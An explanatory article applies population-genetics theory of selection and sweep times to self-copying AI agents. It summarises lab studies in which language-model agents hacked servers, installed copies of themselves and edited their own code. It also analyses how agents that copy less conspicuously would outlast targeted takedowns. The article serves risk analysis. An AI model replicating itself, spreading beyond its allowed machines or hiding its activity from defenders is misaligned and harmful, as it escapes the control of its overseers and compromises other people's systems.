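# How fast replication-favoring variants take over a population of self-copying AI agents

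## What is selection in a population of self-copying AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, such as running commands or moving files. Some agents can now install and start a copy of themselves on another machine. If these copies differ and pass their differences on to their own copies, the variants that leave more working copies become more common. Biologists call this natural selection. Population genetics, the study of how inherited variants rise and fall in frequency, has had a mathematical theory of the speed of selection for about a century. Most of that theory doesn't depend on what the inherited material is, so it applies to files as well as genes.

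Researchers have measured hardly any of the theory's numerical inputs in populations of AI agents outside the laboratory. A few values come from laboratory tests, and the rest are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

### One hundred agents of two kinds

Suppose 100 agents are running on 100 machines. Ninety are the resident, the version that is common at the start. The other ten are a variant, a heritable version of the agent that differs from others in the population. They carry a changed instruction file, which they pass to every copy they make. Each agent makes its copies and then stops. (A parent that keeps running counts as one of its own successors.) Suppose also that a resident agent leaves two working copies on average and a variant agent leaves three, figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

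| Generation | Residents | Variant agents | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 180 | 30 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| 3 | 720 | 270 | 27.3% |

The variant's share, the fraction of the population that carries it, rises because the variant multiplies faster than the residents. The residents' share falls even though they double every generation and nothing attacks them.

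An agent's fitness is the mean number of working copies it leaves per generation, which in the table is 2 for the resident and 3 for the variant. A copy counts as working only if it can copy itself, so an agent that launches ten copies, nine of which crash on starting, has a fitness of 1. The selection coefficient, s, is the variant's fitness divided by the resident's, minus one. In the table, s is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, a 50% advantage per generation, which is very large by the standards of biology. If s were 0.05, the variant would leave 2.1 copies for every 2 the resident leaves.

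If x is the variant's share now, its expected share one generation later is

x′ = x(1 + s) / (1 + sx).

The same rule is easier to use when written as odds. The ratio of variant agents to residents starts at 10 to 90 and grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. This factor depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so it doesn't matter whether the population is growing. If machines ran short and only a third of all attempted copies found a host, both fitnesses would fall to a third of their previous values, s would stay at 0.5, and the last column of the table would not change.

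Converting generations into days requires knowing the copying generation, which is the average time from an agent's start to the start of its copies. With the same 5% advantage, a variant spreads 24 times faster in calendar time if agents copy every hour than if they copy every day. A variant's rise from rare to nearly universal is called a sweep, and the variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

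### Chance and the Wright-Fisher model

The table shows averages, and with only ten agents, luck matters. The owner of one agent's machine may switch it off before the agent has copied itself. Another agent may find three easy hosts in a row. These chance differences in survival and copying also change each variant's share of the population, and are as likely to raise it as to lower it. This change is called drift.

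Geneticists usually study selection and drift together in the Wright-Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and early 1930s. The model holds the population at a fixed number of agents, N, and replaces all of them at once. Each of the N places in the new generation independently draws a parent at random from the old generation, and each variant agent is 1 + s times as likely to be drawn as each resident. The probability p that a place goes to the variant is then x(1 + s)/(1 + sx), the expression given above. The number of variant agents in the new generation follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The variant's new share is on average the value given by the formula for x′, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N).

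With a 5% edge, a starting share of 10% and 100 agents, selection raises the variant's share by an average of 0.45 percentage points in one generation, but the random scatter is about 3.1 points, so chance affects the result much more than selection does. The expected gain is the same in larger populations, while the scatter falls to about 0.31 points with 10,000 agents and 0.03 points with a million. A fitter variant can still easily be lost when only one agent carries it. Among 100 agents, a single agent with a 5% edge has roughly a 35% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, compared with 37% for an agent with no edge.

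In this model, a variant's share fluctuates until it reaches zero or 100%, then stays there unless a new mutation arises. A mutation here is any heritable difference between a copy and its parent, whether accidental or designed. Most of the model's assumptions would not hold for real agents, which would copy themselves at different times, run on a changing number of machines, and be able to reach only some hosts. The model is still a useful baseline because it shows the effects of selection and drift alone.

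### What selection requires

Selection requires variation (the agents differ), inheritance (copies resemble their parents in those differences) and unequal reproduction (the differences affect how many working copies an agent leaves). If any one is missing, the variants' shares of the population can change only by drift.

Of the requirements for selection, variation looks the least certain to be met in AI agents. Cells make occasional mistakes when they copy their DNA, but computers copy files exactly, including the file that holds a language model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behavior). A thousand agents with the same weights, instructions, tools and memory are therefore all the same version. They will not all behave alike, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and because the agents' machines differ, so some will leave more copies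 than others. But their descendants don't inherit this luck, so the differences in copying contribute to drift and not to selection.

Heritable differences can arise in everything around that file. An agent's instructions are text, which it or someone else can edit. Its memory fills with notes. It may gain or lose tools, or rewrite the code that connects the model to the machine. The weights can also differ if someone fine-tunes them by training the model further on new data. Any of these changes is a mutation if the agent's copies inherit it.

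### Can agents copy themselves?

In 2025, RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested four abilities that an AI agent needs to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there. Five leading models succeeded at many of the components, but the team concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. The tasks tested each ability separately, so passing them did not show that a model could complete the whole process.

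The following year, Palisade Research, a group that tests for dangerous AI capabilities, tested the parts together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a running copy there, including the weights, instructions and harness (the software through which a model runs commands). Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced a responding copy in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 9 of 47 (19%).

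Those rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. A measure of fitness should include them, because an agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no copies. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, which lowers its success rate over all runs to about 7%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in the study, 81%, but its result is the least relevant to selection. Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen's. The new machine then ran an agent with Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's skill at installing copies, so this was reproduction without inheritance.

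A success rate per attempt is also not a fitness, because fitness depends on how many working copies an agent leaves and whether those copies can copy themselves. At 33% an agent needs three attempts on average to leave one working copy, and at 19% a little over five. The number of attempts it gets depends on how long it runs before someone shuts it down. When Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that the larger Qwen model had set up, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. Each step used different targets, so the decline may reflect harder targets as much as weaker copies.

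Given a single prompt and no further help, Qwen3.6-27B completed one chain of copies, from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the average as about 50 minutes per successful hop. This is a measured generation time for copying, but it comes from one chain whose designers had supplied the address of each next target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory is probably finding a reachable, breakable machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large models, but they did not test this at scale.

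A network experiment published in June 2026 came closer to a population of self-copying agents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) around an openly available language model. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. Copies started up on an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and only two runs reached a seventh generation.

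Each step along those longest lines took at most 33 hours on average (seven days divided by 5.1), compared with less than one hour in Palisade's chain. Much of the difference must come from time spent on searching and failed attempts. Only 44% of the worm's break-in attempts succeeded, although 88% of the machines it broke into ended up running a copy.

The worm's numbers rose in a roughly straight line and then flattened as the remaining machines proved harder to infect, so each agent left fewer copies as the run went on. With a constant fitness above one, the population would instead have multiplied by the same factor every generation, as in the table. The copies on the 28 of 33 machines without a GPU were also not fully independent, because they had to send their reasoning requests elsewhere. A copy that relies on another agent's model works only while that model is running. In the main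 experiments a shared pool of processors supplied the reasoning, which Guan and colleagues say may have made the spread look faster. They had also planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no active defenses. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore measures the worm's spread in this network and is a poor guide to its fitness in a defended one.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has asked whether a replicator could do without expensive hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They asked a small model to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of the 9 types they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry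 them out in sequence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the network test, in which a worm started on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The larger model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

Zhou and Freeman project that a replicator built on small models would be slow, with a doubling time of days, but nobody has yet observed such a population double. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. This is a serious objection to any forecast of how fast such a replicator would spread among real devices, but it has less force against the narrower finding that a model can do the copying when access is easy. Anthropic's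 advice, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), is to make systems harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Even a slow-growing population would give selection plenty of time to act if nobody could remove it.

### Do the copies differ in ways they pass on?

Palisade's replicas had the same weights and prompt as their parents, but their file paths, startup scripts and configuration formats varied from one copy to the next. Selection requires inherited variation, and most of these differences probably weren't inherited. Each agent chose its own way to set up the next machine, so the setup a parent gave its copy might not reappear when that copy replicated.

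The worm offers a better candidate for mutation. Guan and colleagues had not told their agents to improve themselves, yet on several occasions an agent changed its own code after failed attempts. If such an agent then sends the changed code to the next machine, the change is a mutation. It is a purposeful one, unlike a cell's copying errors, which occur whether or not they are useful.

Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If one lineage (an agent with all its descendants) had the best notes, another had none, and they were otherwise equal, the first would have a selection coefficient of 84/45 − 1, or about 0.87. Selection would mean that lineages with good notes were crowding out lineages with bad ones. The improvement itself was not selection,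 since success can rise across generations when every lineage is learning.

Differences between models could be just as large. If Palisade's two Qwen models shared a network and made equally many attempts, the smaller one's success rate of 33%, against 19% for the larger, would give it an s of about 0.7. Those rates come from 48 and 47 runs with different harnesses, so the true value could be much lower or higher. Neither Palisade nor the worm's builders let two variants compete in one population, so these coefficients are derived from separate success rates rather than observed directly.

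Agents may also differ in replication propensity, which is how strongly an agent tends to copy itself when it could do something else. Air and colleagues distinguish this from capability, which their own tests measured by instructing every agent to copy itself. They cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found no model that tried to replicate unprompted, although scores for the ability to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A stronger propensity may not raise fitness, because copying takes time and attracts attention.

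### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document a self-sustaining population of self-copying AI agents in the wild. The nearest case is an agent that researchers at the security company Symantec described in October. It was designed to run a full cyberattack without human intervention, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built it to take over exposed AI models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A fuller account in Chinese, *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (商傳媒, 2026), adds that each successful intrusion helps pay for the next and that the campaign was ongoing.

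An agent that covers its own costs has solved one of the problems a free-living population would face. But these accounts describe an agent recruiting other people's models, not installing copies of itself, and without copies it has no descendants to inherit its traits.

So the longest lineages available for study are the worm's, which span only seven generations. In that time, a variant with a 5% edge that started at 10% of a large population would reach about 13.5%. In a population of 100, drift could produce or erase a change of that size in a single generation. The same variant would need nearly 190 generations to go from 1% to 99%.

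## How many copying generations does a takeover need?

A variant with a 5% edge needs 189 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. Its odds, x/(1 − x), where x is its share of the population, start at 1 to 99 and end at 99 to 1, so they must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. Each generation multiplies the odds by only 1.05, and 1.05^189 is the first power of 1.05 above 9,801.

### The logistic curve

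If the share starts at x₀ and stands at xₜ after t generations, the odds have grown t times by a factor of 1 + s:

xₜ/(1 − xₜ) = (1 + s)ᵗ × x₀/(1 − x₀).

Taking natural logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into repeated addition:

ln[xₜ/(1 − xₜ)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] + t ln(1 + s).

The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by the same amount every generation, while the variant's share follows an S-shaped logistic curve. With a 5% edge, the share grows by about 0.005 percentage points per generation when the variant is one agent in a thousand, and by about 1.2 points when it is half the population. Growth then slows because fewer residents are left to displace.

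Solving for t gives the time that a variant needs to go from any share x₀ to any share x₁:

t = [ln(x₁/(1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))] / ln(1 + s).

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published this result in 1924, in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*. He calculated that if two types do not interbreed, and 999 of one survive for every 1,000 of the other, the fitter type needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. The formula above gives 9,186. For a dominant trait in a population that mates at random, the same advantage takes 16,582 generations. Selection was fastest, among the systems of inheritance Haldane studied, when offspring copy a single parent, as an agent's copies do.

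Haldane also ran the calculation backwards, estimating the strength of selection from the dates of a sweep. The dark form of the peppered moth made up at most 1% of the moths in Manchester in 1848 and, he assumed, at least 99% by 1898. The moths bred once a year, so the change took place within 50 generations, and dark moths must have survived at least 1.5 times as often as pale ones. Forty years later, Haldane recalled in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* that few biologists had believed him, because they were used to thinking of advantages of 1% or less. By then, fieldwork in a smoke-blackened wood had suggested that the dark moths there were at least twice as fit as the pale ones.

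### Sweep times

The edges in this table are assumptions, and the times follow from the formula, rounded up to a whole generation.

| Selection coefficient (s) | From 0.1% to 50% | From 0.1% to 99% | From one in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 695 | 1,156 | 1,851 |
| 5% | 142 | 236 | 378 |
| 10% | 73 | 121 | 194 |
| 50% | 18 | 29 | 46 |

For comparison, Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, put the selection coefficient of drug resistance in malaria at roughly 2% to 12% per generation. Their formula divides by s instead of ln(1 + s), which lowers the estimated length of a sweep from 0.1% to 99% by five or six generations. That difference is negligible for a sweep of 236 generations but substantial for one of 29.

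When s is small, halving it doubles the takeover time. The starting share has much less influence. A variant that starts a thousand times rarer has to multiply its odds by an extra factor of about 1,000, which takes 142 more generations at s = 5%, whatever the original starting share. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls the delay from a rare start the "seed penalty".

A variant stays rare for much of its takeover. With a 5% edge and a start at one in a million, it spends 189 of its 378 generations below 1% of the population and 238 below 10%. It then takes about 90 generations to go from 10% to 90%. When the variant's share is 0.1%, a random inspection of 100 agents has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Hastings and colleagues call the equivalent stage in drug resistance "the period of complacency".

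*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports sweeps in a population of 100 very small language models. Each model wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and mistakes in the writing were the mutations. The original model copied itself exactly in 2 of 24 attempts. A mutation in generation 2 raised this to 12 of 21, and another in generation 3 raised it to 21 of 25. After 16 generations, all 88 models that could still reproduce carried both mutations.

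The formula roughly reproduces the second sweep. The mutation raised the number of exact copies from 12 to 21, an edge of 75%. Only 7 to 12 models could reproduce when it appeared, so it started at a share of about 10%. At that edge, growing from 10% to 99% takes 13 generations, which puts the end of the sweep at generation 16. This is a loose check, because each copy count comes from a single model and chance has a large effect in so small a population. A 75% edge is also easy to gain when the original copies so poorly, so this sweep is weak evidence about agents that already copy well.

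### From generations to days

The next table converts the sweep from 0.1% to 99% into calendar time.

| Selection coefficient (s) | One copying generation per hour | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 days | 3.2 years | 22 years |
| 5% | 10 days | 236 days | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 5 days | 121 days | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 29 hours | 29 days | 29 weeks |

The first two of these copying times were measured in the laboratory. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran, each copy took about 54 minutes. At that rate, a variant with a 5% edge would complete this sweep in about nine days. At 33 hours per generation, the worm's slowest pace, the sweep would take most of a year. Copying would probably be slower outside the laboratory.

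The copying method also matters. In Hintze's comparison, a model that copies its weights needs only a file copy, while one that trains its offspring on its own output needs days of GPU time.

A generation of AI can also mean one cycle of training and deploying a model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses this definition and puts the cycle at three months to a year. At that rate, the 236 generations in the table would last between 59 and 236 years. A forecast that combines the selection coefficient for one kind of generation with the duration of the other could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

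### Growth rates, and variants that copy sooner

Real agents would not all copy at the same moment, so it is often easier to work in continuous time. Let the number of variant agents grow at a rate r₁ per day and the number of residents at a rate r₂. The logarithm of the odds then rises by r₁ − r₂ per day, and the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = (r₁ − r₂) x(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation for two types. The product x(1 − x) is the chance that the first of two randomly picked agents is a variant and the second is a resident. It is largest at x = 0.5, where the S-curve is steepest.

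Overall growth again drops out because the equation contains only the difference between the two growth rates. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, derive this equation for a population that has filled its environment, where crowding lowers both growth rates by the same amount.

Crowding may not affect all variants equally. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, works through a case in which one type grows faster but both stop growing at the same population size. The selection coefficient falls to zero as the population approaches that size. Similarly, an agent variant whose only advantage is filling empty machines faster could gain share while the population expands, then stop gaining once no empty machines are left.

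Growth rates also account for copying speed, which a count of copies per generation leaves out. If an agent leaves R working copies every T days, its lineage grows at a rate of ln(R)/T per day. Suppose that residents and variants both leave two working copies, but residents take 24 hours and variants take 20. Their fitness per generation is identical, so s is zero. Per day, however, the resident's growth rate is 0.69 and the variant's is 0.83. The difference of 0.14 takes the variant from 0.1% to 99% of the population in 83 days, and has the same effect as a 15% edge per resident generation. If the variant also left 2.1 copies instead of 2, the takeover would take 58 days, compared with 236 days if it left the extra copies but copied no faster than residents.

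This benefit depends on growth. If a shortage of hosts holds both types to one working copy per generation, ln(R) is zero for both, and copying sooner gives no advantage. If instead takedowns limit the population by removing a fixed fraction of agents per day, a faster copier keeps its advantage because takedowns remove fewer of its agents before they copy.

Fast copying also doesn't help a variant if the copies don't work. In an earlier run of his experiment, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how quickly they could build themselves, which depended on how few resources they used. In generation 17, a mutant that had barely trained its own model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

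Fitness is measured on two scales that are easy to confuse. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes Malthusian fitness, which is a growth rate, from Wrightian fitness, which counts offspring per generation. A common mistake is to divide the variant's growth rate by the resident's, subtract one, and treat the result as s. Chevin shows that for cells that reproduce by splitting in two, this overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44. The correct s is the difference between the two growth rates multiplied by the resident's generation time.

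### Good and bad generations

So far the variant has had the same edge in every generation. Suppose instead that it alternates between leaving twice as many copies as the resident in one generation and 0.4 times as many in the next. The odds are then multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two generations, so the variant is dying out, even though the average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2, which looks like a 20% advantage.

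In the long run, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness wins, which is equivalent to having the highest average log fitness. Over two generations, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two fitness values, so the variant's is √0.8, or about 0.89, relative to the resident's. One very bad generation can therefore outweigh many good ones, and a generation with no survivors outweighs any number of them.

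In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao apply this to AI lineages whose members share weights or infrastructure, so they can all fail together. In one example, this happens in 5% of generations. An AI instance that spends all its resources on replication leaves 2 copies in a normal generation and none in a failure. An instance that spends a tenth of its resources on helping people leaves 1.8 copies in a normal generation but 1 in a failure, because people restore it.

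| Lineage | Normal generation | Failure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replicate only | 2 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Half help people | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| All help people | 1.8 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The lineage with the highest arithmetic mean disappears at the first failure. The mixed lineage does best over time, but it gains only about 1.7% per generation on the all-helping one. Lo and Zhao prove that the expected time for the best type to overtake another is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth-rate advantage. If the mixed lineage started a thousand times smaller, it would need at least 413 generations on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration, so the example shows the mechanism but doesn't predict how real lineages would fare.

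In a varying environment, the log odds fluctuate around a straight line. Over t generations, the fluctuations grow like √t while the trend grows like t, so an inferior type can lead for a long time before the trend outweighs the fluctuations.

### Waiting for the variant to arise

All these times assume that the variant already exists. In a population of identical agents, someone or something must first produce it. Let N be the number of copies made per generation, U the fraction of them that carry a new and useful heritable change, and P the chance that such a change survives its first generations, when it can easily be lost by chance. Lasting variants then arise at a rate of NUP per generation, and the average wait for the first is 1/(NUP) generations.

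Hastings and colleagues estimate that a new malaria mutation with a 5% advantage has a 90% to 99% chance of being lost early. The next table uses the favorable end of that range, a 10% chance of survival (P = 0.1), and an assumed rate of one useful change per million copies, each with s = 5%.

| Agents | Average wait for a lasting variant | Sweep from one agent to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 generations | 283 generations |
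| 1,000,000 | 10 generations | 378 generations |

A population a hundred times larger waits a hundredth as long, while its sweep takes only a third longer. In the smaller population, most of the time to takeover is spent waiting, and in the larger one nearly all of it is the sweep itself. (Variants that survive tend to have had a lucky start, so the real sweeps would be somewhat shorter.)

The wait is also much harder to predict than the sweep. It follows an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most likely but a few are very long. If the average wait is 1,000 generations, the variant has a 10% chance of arriving within 105 generations and a 10% chance of taking more than 2,300.

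Nobody has measured U for AI agents. One in a million may be far too low for agents that can edit their own code. Some of the worm's agents did edit theirs, although those edits may not have been useful or inherited.

### When the curve fails

If useful changes are common, a second one will appear before the first has finished spreading. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (2021) gives the time to fixation as roughly ln(N)/s generations, and sweeps happen one at a time only if new beneficial mutations are unlikely within that time. In the population of a million agents above, a new lasting variant arises every 10 generations and each sweep takes 378, so dozens would be spreading at once.

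Biologists call the resulting competition clonal interference. It lengthens the time any one mutation takes to reach fixation, according to the 2016 review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*. The population may still be adapting quickly, but the logistic curve no longer predicts which variant will take over, or when.

The formula also assumes full mixing, meaning that every agent can compete with every other for the same hosts. In simulations the review describes, beneficial mutations spread through spatially structured populations as a slow outward wave. A variant that can reach only neighboring machines would probably spread similarly, and more slowly than the tables suggest.

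The assumption that s is constant is perhaps the least realistic. Haldane listed it among his own model's simplifications, noting that selection in nature always varies from year to year and from place to place. In malaria simulations by Hastings and colleagues, a mutation that made parasites 1.4 times as resistant to a drug had a selection coefficient of 0.056 when 15% of people were infected, but only about 0.005 when 1.5% were, probably because fewer people were taking the drug. With that drop, the time needed for the mutation to spread from 0.1% to 99% of parasites would rise from about 210 generations to about 2,300.

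## When does a stronger tendency to replicate raise fitness?

The takeover times above were calculated for assumed values of s. For a variant with a stronger tendency to replicate, even the sign of s is uncertain, because more copying attempts can also lead to more failures and an earlier shutdown.

Let a be the number of copying attempts an agent makes per day, q the chance that an attempt gives a working copy, and L the agent's expected lifetime in days. Its fitness is then

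W = a × q × L.

This counts copies over the agent's whole life, so a parent that keeps running doesn't count again as its own successor. If the agent faces a constant removal rate of m per day, from takedowns, crashes and everything else, L is 1/m. Comparing a variant (a′, q′, L′) with the resident gives

1 + s = (a′/a) × (q′/q) × (L′/L).

Because the three ratios multiply, doubling one is worth nothing if another halves. Propensity acts directly only on a′/a.

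### A variant that tries twice as often

The numbers in this table are assumptions. The resident attempts one copy a day, and the variant attempts two.

| Version | Attempts per day | Chance an attempt works | Removal rate per day | Expected lifetime | Working copies | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 days | 2.0 | – |
| Variant, removal up by half | 2 | 20% | 15% | 6.7 days | 2.67 | +0.33 |
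| Variant, removal doubled | 2 | 20% | 20% | 5 days | 2.0 | 0 |
| Variant, removal doubled and worse copies | 2 | 16% | 20% | 5 days | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The variant still has a large advantage if its removal rate rises by half, but if the rate doubles, the shorter life exactly cancels the extra attempts. If the success rate also falls from 20% to 16%, perhaps because the agent skips checks to save time, s becomes negative.

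These values of s apply to a population of steady size. While machines are plentiful, timing matters too, because copies made early start copying sooner. Each type then grows at a rate of aq − m per day, which is 0.10 for the resident and 0.12 for the variant in the bottom row, so this variant would gain share during an expansion even though its s is −0.2. Once crowding halves both types' chance of success, the resident's growth rate falls to zero and the variant's to −0.04, and the variant starts to lose share. Selection therefore favors a higher propensity to replicate in an expanding population than in a crowded one.

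Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use similar accounting to determine whether a population grows at all. In their simplest model, an attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its agents during that time. The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. The smaller Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in 33% of attempts. At that rate, with one copy per success, a population would grow as long as it lost less than a third of its agents during each attempt. A higher propensity shortens τ, which leaves less time for losses between attempts.

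### The trade-off in parasites

Parasites face the same arithmetic. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* gives a parasite's fitness as the rate at which an infected host meets susceptible ones, times the chance of transmission per contact, times the duration of the infection. These correspond to an agent's attempts, success rate and lifetime. Biologists call the product R₀, the average number of new infections that one infection causes when every host is susceptible. In the version that Gupta (2024), in *Darwin review*, uses,

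R₀ = β/(σ + α),

where β is the transmission rate, σ the rate at which hosts recover and α the rate at which the disease kills them, a measure of its virulence. If infection with one strain protects a host against all the others, the strain with the highest R₀ eventually displaces the rest. Strains that escape each other's immunity can coexist, as agent variants might if they used different kinds of machine.

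If β, σ and α could change independently, a parasite would evolve to spread fast and do no harm. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* explains that most models assume a trade-off, in which improving one component worsens another. For instance, a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may spread more easily but also be more likely to kill the host.

In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May tested this idea on the myxoma virus, which Australia had released in 1950 to control rabbits. The released strain was extremely virulent, but over the next decade the virus's virulence settled at an intermediate level. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes their analysis, which assumed that all strains were equally transmissible and compared only how long infections lasted. More virulent strains took rabbits longer to clear but killed them more often, so infections with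 intermediate strains lasted longest and those strains had the highest fitness.

Transmission probably differed as well. *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites* reports that the mildest strains caused fewer of the skin lesions from which mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus. Experiments confirmed the link between virulence and transmission. HIV may be another example. Gupta reports that Ugandan patients with more virus in their blood were more likely to infect their partners but also lost immune cells faster. The typical level of virus declined over 20 years, as the trade-off theory had predicted.

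*The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes that if transmission rises in a straight line with virulence, parasites evolve maximum virulence. Selection favors intermediate virulence only if each further increase in virulence adds less transmission than the last.

The same is true of agents. Suppose that 20% of attempts work and that an agent's removal rate is 8% per day plus 2% times the square of its daily attempts. Squaring makes the risk of detection climb faster than activity. Fitness is then

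W = 0.2a / (0.08 + 0.02a²).

An agent leaves 2.0 working copies if it makes one attempt a day, 2.5 if it makes two, 2.0 if it makes four and 1.2 if it makes eight. Doubling the rate from one attempt to two gives a selection coefficient (s) of 0.25, while doubling it from two to four gives −0.2. If the removal rate instead rose linearly with attempts, at 8% plus 2% per daily attempt, fitness would keep rising toward 10 and selection would always favor more copying.

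No published test appears to have measured which curve real agents would face. Guan and colleagues released their worm in a network with no active defenders, so copying more often did not raise its risk of being taken down.

### Takedowns that change the selection coefficient

The removal curve depends partly on what defenders do, so a change of policy also changes s. Two policies can raise the resident's removal rate equally and still favor opposite variants. Suppose the resident makes two attempts a day, the best rate in the example above. Untargeted takedowns could quadruple the removal rate that all agents share, from 8% to 32% a day. Takedowns aimed at conspicuous copiers could quadruple the part that depends on activity, from 2% to 8% times the square of the number of daily attempts.

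| Attempts per day | Fitness before | With more untargeted removal | With more targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.59 |

Both policies cut the resident's fitness from 2.5 to 1.0, which would be just enough to stop the population from growing. But under untargeted removal, a variant that makes four attempts a day has an s of 0.25 and can restart growth. An agent likely to disappear soon anyway loses little by being conspicuous. Under targeted removal, the variant with an s of 0.25 makes only one attempt a day.

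Targeted takedowns slow copying, but they leave behind the agents that are hardest to notice. Selection could favor any heritable change that makes copying less visible, even if agents try to copy themselves just as often. An estimate of the selection coefficient s from before a policy change is a poor guide to the population afterwards.

The same kind of shift occurred in myxoma. Gupta notes that the rabbits became more resistant while the virus was evolving, which reduced the transmission advantage of very mild strains. The removal rate could also change without any new policy. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a constant fraction of agents disappears, but suggest letting this fraction grow with the population, since a larger population may lead to more detection. A variant that spread while agents were few might then lose its advantage once they became common.

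### Selection on working copies and on speed

In Hintze's population of 100 small language models, the first mutation to take over reduced the number of copies a model attempted. Each model had a fixed budget of 40 TFLOP (trillion floating-point operations) per generation, which it used first to train itself and then to make offspring, at 1 TFLOP each. The original model took 15.6 TFLOP to train, which left enough for 24 offspring. Hintze drew 100 at random from all the models' offspring to form the next generation. Broken offspring could be drawn too, but they left no descendants.

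Hintze built the original model to copy itself badly. Its copy fidelity, the fraction of copies that are exact, was about 5.5%. By generation 16, the average fidelity of the models that could reproduce had reached 92%.

Two mutations caused this rise. Each removed a line break between two lines of settings, which disabled both lines. The first mutation made the network slightly wider and the second raised its learning rate, so the models memorized their own program better.

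| Model | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6 TFLOP | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 TFLOP | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 TFLOP | 25 | 21 |

If we use exact copies as a proxy for working copies, the first mutation had a selection coefficient (s) of 12/2 − 1 = 5. The model carrying it took more resources to train and made 12.5% fewer offspring than the original, but each offspring was almost seven times as likely to be exact. The second mutation increased the number of exact copies by a further 75%, through about 19% more offspring and a 47% higher success rate. A model with both mutations made 10.5 times as many exact copies as the original, so its s was 9.5.

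The value for the first mutation is rough because it is based on only two exact copies. At the original model's usual fidelity of 5.5%, 24 offspring would include 1.3 exact copies on average, and s would be about 8. Advantages this large cannot continue, because once fidelity is 92%, even perfect copying would produce only 9% more exact copies.

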